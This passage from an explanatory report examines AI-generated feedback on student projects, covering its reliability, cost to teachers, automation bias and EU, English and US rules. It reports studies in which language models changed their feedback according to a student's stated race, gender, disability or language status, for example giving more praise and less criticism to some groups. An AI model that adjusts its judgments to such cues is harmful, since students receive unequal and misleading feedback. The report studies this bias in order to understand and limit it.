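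The model tends to justify whichever verdict it has already written, so both verdicts can come with plausible reasons. Lowering the temperature makes the verdict repeatable, but does not make it correct. If the case for the tap is weak, the model in this example will get it wrong almost every time with that setting. Students usually can't change the temperature in an ordinary chatbot.

How often a model changes its feedback on the same project is largely unknown. Agostini and Picasso set the temperature to 0.2 and compared different models, but did not compare repeated responses from the same model. Mixtral criticised the content of 5 of the 35 projects and GPT-4o of 8, while Gemini, Mistral Large and Qwen2 each criticised 30. If those scores are even roughly right, whether a team's content was criticised depended heavily on which model reviewed it. A researcher could measure a single model's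 consistency with little effort by sending it the same 30 drafts five times each and counting how often its main criticism changed.

### Comments that depend on who the student seems to be

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested whether a model comments differently on the same work when it has information about the student. They asked four models, all now old, to act as an English teacher and comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or a statement that the student was an English language learner.

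For each label, Tan and colleagues found the 20 words that most distinguished the labelled comments from a comparison set and calculated what share of the comments those words made up. They left out very common words and words about the essay topic.

| Label added to the request | Share without a label | Share with the label | Typical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | spelling, vocabulary, tense |
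| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | try, easier, shorter |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | let's, great, love |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | powerful, experience, systemic |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | cultural, family, English |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | respect, culture, academic |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | empathy, feel, love |

When students were labelled as English learners, comments shifted from evidence and argument to grammar. Students labelled Hispanic also got more comments about their English, although the request didn't include their first language. GPT-4o told one student labelled Asian that writing a capital "I" would show "self-respect and attention to detail". Students labelled Black, female or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism, while those labelled white or male got more comments about evidence.

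The percentages overstate the strength of this evidence. Tan and colleagues chose the words because they were more common in the labelled comments, then measured the increase in those same comments, so an increase was almost guaranteed. The difference in content is still real, because each word had to be statistically significant in more than one model. A fairer test of its size replaced the labels with only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, and so measured the words in different comments from those used to choose them. Some of the same patterns appeared, but they were smaller and less consistent.

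The instructions also called for comments that would "best address the student's needs", which encouraged the models to use the label. Teachers seldom mention a student's race in a request, but they might well mention that the student is learning English. A teacher who wants simpler wording can ask for that instead, which gives the model no reason to stop discussing the argument.

Less obvious cues can also affect feedback. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that swapping gendered words in an essay, such as "he" for "she", changed the feedback by a small to medium amount. Comments were more often phrased as orders when the essay had female cues, and as options, such as "You could develop", when it had male cues. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the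 student's supposed race, family income and type of school. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the gender study reports bias even in the latest models of its time.

None of these experiments used projects. A report on a kettle written by four students gives few clues about any one of them, so feedback on a team's joint draft may be less affected than feedback on an essay. Feedback on individual reflections and in private chats, where students describe themselves, is probably more affected.

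### Compared with teachers' own mistakes

Teachers also make mistakes, and a fair comparison would need their error rate. Yu found that frameworks for judging feedback do not usually treat accuracy as a separate quality because they assume the teacher is right, so there is no established figure to compare with an assumed 5 per cent. If 2 per cent of a teacher's comments were wrong, 18 per cent of sets of ten would contain a mistake, so a teacher would also mislead some teams at every milestone.

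Teachers' judgements also vary, so the *CoGrader* instructors returned to reports they had already marked. Experienced researchers reached only 77 per cent on TASTE, so even specialists often disagree about open-ended work.

Tan and colleagues think the models' biases reflect those of teachers, because models learn from text that people have written. They cite research showing that teachers, especially white teachers, overpraise students from minority groups and avoid criticising their work for fear of seeming racist. Other studies they cite found lower expectations for students with learning disabilities and students learning English.

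Direct comparisons have mostly measured something other than accuracy. The Padua experiment compared the marks of revised projects. Chen, Haldar and colleagues describe a randomised study in a German seminar for trainee primary teachers. Students got comments either from a teacher or from Llama 3, which had ten of the teacher's earlier comments as examples. Those who did not know the source found the two about equally helpful. Both studies could have had the same results even if one source had made more mistakes, as long as students ignored the bad comments or the marking did not penalise their effects.

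A model's mistakes may also spread further than a teacher's, because a popular model can give the same bad advice in every course that uses it. The kettle team's teacher will also see the prototype in week three and can withdraw a comment that turns out to be wrong, but a model that commented on the draft in week two will have no information about the prototype unless the team provides it.

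## Who checks the feedback: teachers, students and the law

Many tools send comments straight to students, and a teacher can't withdraw a bad comment without seeing it. Human oversight means that a person can check, correct or stop what a model tells students. How well this works depends on who sees a comment before the student acts on it, what that person can compare it with, and whether they can change it.

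If the tool wrongly comments that the kettle report never gives the full kettle's weight, a teacher with the report open can find the weight, but one who sees only the comment will probably approve it. A teacher can still correct a comment the tool has already sent, but the team may have wasted an evening on it by then.

### Four arrangements

The hours in this table are for the kettle course, with 30 teams, four milestones and ten comments on each draft.

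| Arrangement | Who sees a comment before the team acts on it | What they can compare it with | What they can change | Teacher's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher approves every comment | The teacher, then the team | The draft, if there is time to read it, and what the teacher knows of the team | Any comment | 20 to 40 |
| Teacher audits one draft in five | The teacher for six drafts per milestone, the team alone for the other 24 | The same, for the audited drafts | The audited comments, and the instructions for the next batch | 8 |
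| Teacher sets the criteria in advance | The team | Its own draft and the rubric | The team can ignore a comment, and the teacher can change the instructions later | Preparation only |
| Students judge alone | The team | Its own draft and whatever it already knows | The team can ignore a comment or ask again | None |

A second model that screens comments, as Ul Haq proposes, could reduce the number of bad ones under any of these arrangements. But no person sees the comments it lets through, so it is not human oversight.

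### What approval costs

At one minute per comment, approving everything takes

30 teams × 4 milestones × 10 comments = 1,200 comments = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

Writing the comments by hand would take 40 hours at Haswell's rate of 20 minutes per draft. Approving them would take half that time only if the teacher doesn't check them against the drafts, because a minute is only enough to read a comment and decide whether it sounds right. If reading each draft takes ten minutes, the 120 drafts add another 20 hours, which cancels the saving.

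Asking for three comments per draft instead of ten saves the teacher more time than reading faster. Approving the 360 comments takes six hours. Including the reading, the teacher spends 26 hours over the whole project, 14 fewer than with ten comments per draft.

Approval also delays the feedback. Each milestone produces 300 comments, which take five hours to approve even if the teacher doesn't read the drafts. A teacher with two free hours every weekday would finish on the third day. If the teacher also reads the drafts, the feedback takes all week, as it did before the course had a model.

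An audit is much cheaper, but it catches a different kind of mistake. At an assumed error rate of 5 per cent, an audit of one draft in five will miss about 48 of the course's 60 bad comments. It is better at finding faults that recur. Suppose the model wrongly tells three of the 30 teams that the rubric requires a marketing plan. The chance that none of the three is among the six audited drafts is

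24/30 × 23/29 × 22/28 = 0.50

If the model gives ten teams the same wrong feedback, the chance of missing the error falls to about 7 per cent. The teacher can then correct the instructions for everyone, though teams that have already read their comments will also need an apology.

### Why people approve mistakes

People who supervise a mostly reliable machine tend to accept its output too readily, partly because mistakes are rare. Psychologists call this automation bias. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a teacher reads 19 sound comments for every bad one, and after a few dozen sound ones it is natural to read faster.

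Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured this effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, using pictures that resembled baggage scans. People missed about 7 per cent of the target objects when half the pictures contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading comments is a different task, so the figure may not apply. If teachers did miss 30 per cent of the bad comments, 18 of the 60 would reach students even after at least 20 hours of checking.

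The review process also encourages teachers to approve comments. Wrong comments are usually as fluent as right ones. Approving a comment takes one click, while rejecting it means opening the draft, finding the passage and perhaps writing a replacement. Teachers cannot tell from a list of comments what the model failed to mention, such as the missing weight limit in the kettle requirements.

Teachers can avoid some of this by forming their own opinion first. In the Kazakh seminar groups, an instructor commented on every draft before the model turned those comments into suggestions. This gives the teacher something to compare the model's text with, but it saves time only on writing, since the teacher still has to read every draft.

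#### What faculty report

In *STEM Faculty Perspectives on Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026), de Silva, Song and colleagues describe focus groups with 29 science and engineering faculty at San Francisco State University. Twenty-seven had used generative AI in their teaching, but only two had used it to give students feedback and one to automate some grading. Most used it to prepare courses, for instance by writing quiz questions.

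These instructors said they spent less time writing material and more time reviewing, refining and verifying what the model produced. De Silva and colleagues conclude that AI had changed the work without necessarily reducing it. Nobody timed the work, and most of it involved teaching materials, so this is only indirect evidence about feedback. But quiz questions should be easier to check than comments on a project, because the instructor knows the right answers.

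Some of the instructors recorded spoken feedback and had AI condense it into a few written sentences, which made grading faster. As in Kazakhstan, the instructors judged the work first and the model only handled the wording. Other instructors had students check the AI's feedback by reviewing a piece of code themselves, then requesting an AI review of the same code and comparing the two. In Ates's similar reflective design, students marked their own drafts before reading the tool's comments.

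The focus groups show that teachers check AI output, but not how well they check it. A researcher could measure this by planting a known number of false comments in a batch of AI feedback and counting how many of the false ones teachers approve.

### A class where the teacher set the criteria

In *Advancing Project-Based Learning Through Iterative AI Feedback*, Marianne Rule describes in detail how she set the criteria in advance for her students at Merion Mercy Academy, a Catholic girls' school in Pennsylvania. Sixteen girls aged 14 and 15 did five projects in a religion course over 16 weeks. Once they had drafted a core part of a project, they could use Flint, an educational platform running on the language model Claude, as often as they liked. They could also book a conference with Rule.

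Rule gave Flint the rubric for each project and required each reply to include a comment tied to the rubric, quotations from the student's work showing where the comment applied, and open questions about what to do next. She also taught the girls to challenge comments they disagreed with. Over the five projects she withdrew the checklists and then the sample prompts, so that the help worked as scaffolding.

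No one else saw a comment before the student acted on it, but Rule could control the feedback through the instructions. After the first project, the girls' reflections and her own notes showed that the comments were too wordy, so she switched Flint to a more concise style. The platform also logged every exchange, so she could see students' questions and the replies.

The students caught at least one mistake themselves. One project was a box of materials for teaching four- and five-year-olds about faith, and Flint wrongly assumed that the student's explanations had to suit children of that age. She knew the assignment, so she could reply that the explanations were meant for high-school students. A mistake about theology would have been harder to spot. Rule doesn't report how many wrong comments the girls accepted, although she could have counted them from the logs.

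Every girl asked Flint for feedback before asking Rule, and all but one of their conferences with Rule took place just before a project was due. By then, Flint's comments had already influenced the drafts. The girls seem to have treated Rule as the final check. At the end, ten of the 16 preferred her feedback and the other six trusted both.

Twelve girls said they had become more confident about using feedback independently. Rule taught, graded and studied the class herself and had no comparison group, so the girls might have gained as much confidence from five projects with her alone. They also did the same analytical writing task at the start and end, but Rule doesn't report the scores. Her study shows that one teacher can run this arrangement with 16 students, but it gives little idea of how it would work with 120, when the teacher could not read most of the logs.

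### Courses without a record

Most courses have no chatbot logs. *PBL Meets AI*, by Divjak, Svetec and Pažur Aničić, covers six courses at the University of Zagreb between 2022 and 2024. Students in these courses worked on projects or problems that counted for 10 to 60 per cent of the grade. The researchers learned about AI use from students' own accounts and teachers' impressions of the finished work, and did not collect the chatbot conversations.

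Students' accounts may leave out much of their AI use. In one course of 32 students, mostly working schoolteachers, two-thirds of those who answered a questionnaire said they would have used AI even without being told to, and a third said they would not have mentioned it in their references. In three of the six courses, teachers had not recommended AI, so students had even less reason to report it.

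A teacher who hasn't seen a team's conversations with the model cannot tell whether a weak project resulted from bad advice or from the team ignoring good advice. The Chinese product-design course has the same problem. When students use their own chatbot accounts, only they judge the chatbot's comments, whatever the course policy says. A teacher could ask each team to hand in its chatbot conversation along with its draft. This would take little effort, but students could still leave some exchanges out.

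### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. One high-risk category covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when a school uses those outcomes to steer a student's learning. The duties include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight (Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to override or disregard its output, and the Act names automation bias as a tendency they should be aware of.

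These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI systems used in education. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may well include those made for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

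Schools that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Before the July amendment, they had to ensure that understanding. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that watched the kettle team through a webcam and offered help when someone looked frustrated would probably be illegal.

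#### Comments without a grade

Whether the high-risk category includes a tool that comments on drafts but gives no grade depends on what counts as evaluating learning outcomes. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), only evaluation that contributes to a final decision about a student does. Feedback that supports learning while it is still going on does not. Applied to the kettle course, the draft gives these results:

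| Tool | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Comments on drafts and gives no mark | No |
| Suggests a milestone mark that counts towards the final grade | Yes |
| Gives feedback, then sends the teacher a report with grades that the teacher uses to set the final one | Yes |
| Calculates the average of marks the teacher has already given | No, because an exemption covers narrow procedural tasks |

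The third row means that a tool can be high-risk even if its main purpose is to help students improve. A school that wants to avoid that category would have to keep the tool's output out of its grading.

The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities enforcing the Act to use them as a benchmark. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 June and planned to finish the guidelines before the duties apply.

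CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation, disputes the exclusion of ungraded feedback. CDT Europe argues that feedback during a course can significantly influence what students learn, so the Act should treat it like final assessment. The e-Assessment Association's *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* gives the assessment industry's view that AI has many uses in assessment and that regulators should not treat them all alike. Before the draft appeared, the AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025) had already asked the Commission to clear up uncertainties in the high-risk rules, concentrating on the education category.

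CDT Europe has a point, because the Act itself refers to steering the learning process, which is close to what feedback does. Its argument is especially strong for projects, because bad advice on the kettle team's requirements in week two can lower the grade in week four, even though the tool never suggests a mark. But treating every commenting tool as high-risk would put the same duties on a small tool that checks whether a report is complete, like the one at Insper, as on a system that decides who passes. A reasonable compromise would be to require logs and a way for teachers to correct comments, without the other high-risk duties.

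The draft guidelines also classify tools by their intended use, which may not match what teachers do with them. A teacher might buy a tool meant only to comment on students' drafts and later use its comments to decide marks. CDT Europe wants the guidelines to specify when an organisation that changes a tool's purpose in this way takes on the developer's responsibilities.

### England's product standards

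The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), last updated on 19 January 2026, sets standards for AI products in England's schools and colleges. The standards are mainly for developers and suppliers, but schools can also use them to judge which products are safe. They are not law, although many of them refer to laws that bind suppliers, such as data protection rules.

The EU's high-risk category depends on grading, but most of these standards cover any product that students use directly. A tool that only comments on drafts should therefore record what students ask and what the model replies, alert staff to signs that a student may be at risk, and report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking for them and how often it does so.

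By default, products should start with hints or partial steps, and give a final answer or full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. This helps prevent the product's work from replacing the student's, but it suits exercises better than projects, where it is hard to say whether suggesting a tap at the base is a hint or an answer. The department lists pasting text into an answer box as a sign of over-reliance, but many students would also submit a draft they had written themselves that way.

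The evidence for starting with hints is also mixed. Hints avoided harm in the Turkish school experiment but led the US college students to learn less.

In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) writes that many of the changes reflect what students said in a consultation, and suspects that many tools now in schools fall short of the new sections. One new section discourages products from using phrases such as "I think" or presenting themselves as people, except in short role-plays with a teaching purpose. The Padua researchers told their model to respond as a university professor, which might not meet this standard in an English school.

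### Pupils' data and US guidance

Logs make oversight possible, but they also mean that a company holds students' drafts, questions and sometimes personal confidences. The English standards try to limit how much of these confidences teachers see. Under them, a product should report how personally or emotionally a student is engaging with it, but reveal what the student wrote only if there is a safeguarding concern.

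The standards also require suppliers to have a lawful basis for using personal data commercially, including to train models. Suppliers need permission to use students' work in this way too, because students own the copyright in it. For anyone under 18, a parent or guardian must give permission. If four 16-year-olds wrote the kettle report together, the supplier would presumably need permission from all four families.

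The European Commission has also updated its non-binding advice to teachers on AI and student data, which now covers generative AI and human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

The United States has no federal law that classifies feedback tools by risk. In a July 2025 letter, the US Department of Education told grant recipients that they could spend federal money on AI tools, including tutoring tools, as long as they followed existing law. The letter recommends that educators lead the use of AI and that schools protect students' data, but it does not specify who should check a model's comments.

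The main existing law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, generally prevents schools that receive federal money from disclosing students' records without written consent from a parent, or from the student once they are 18 or at college. A school can share records with a company that does work its own staff would otherwise do, provided the school controls how the company uses the records. The school probably doesn't have that control when a teacher pastes drafts with students' names on them into a personal chatbot account. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act also requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13.

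Removing names before sending a draft reduces the risk under all these rules and takes away one of the cues that changed the models' comments in Tan and colleagues' experiments. This is easy with a team's report on a kettle, but harder with individual reflections, because students often describe themselves in the text.
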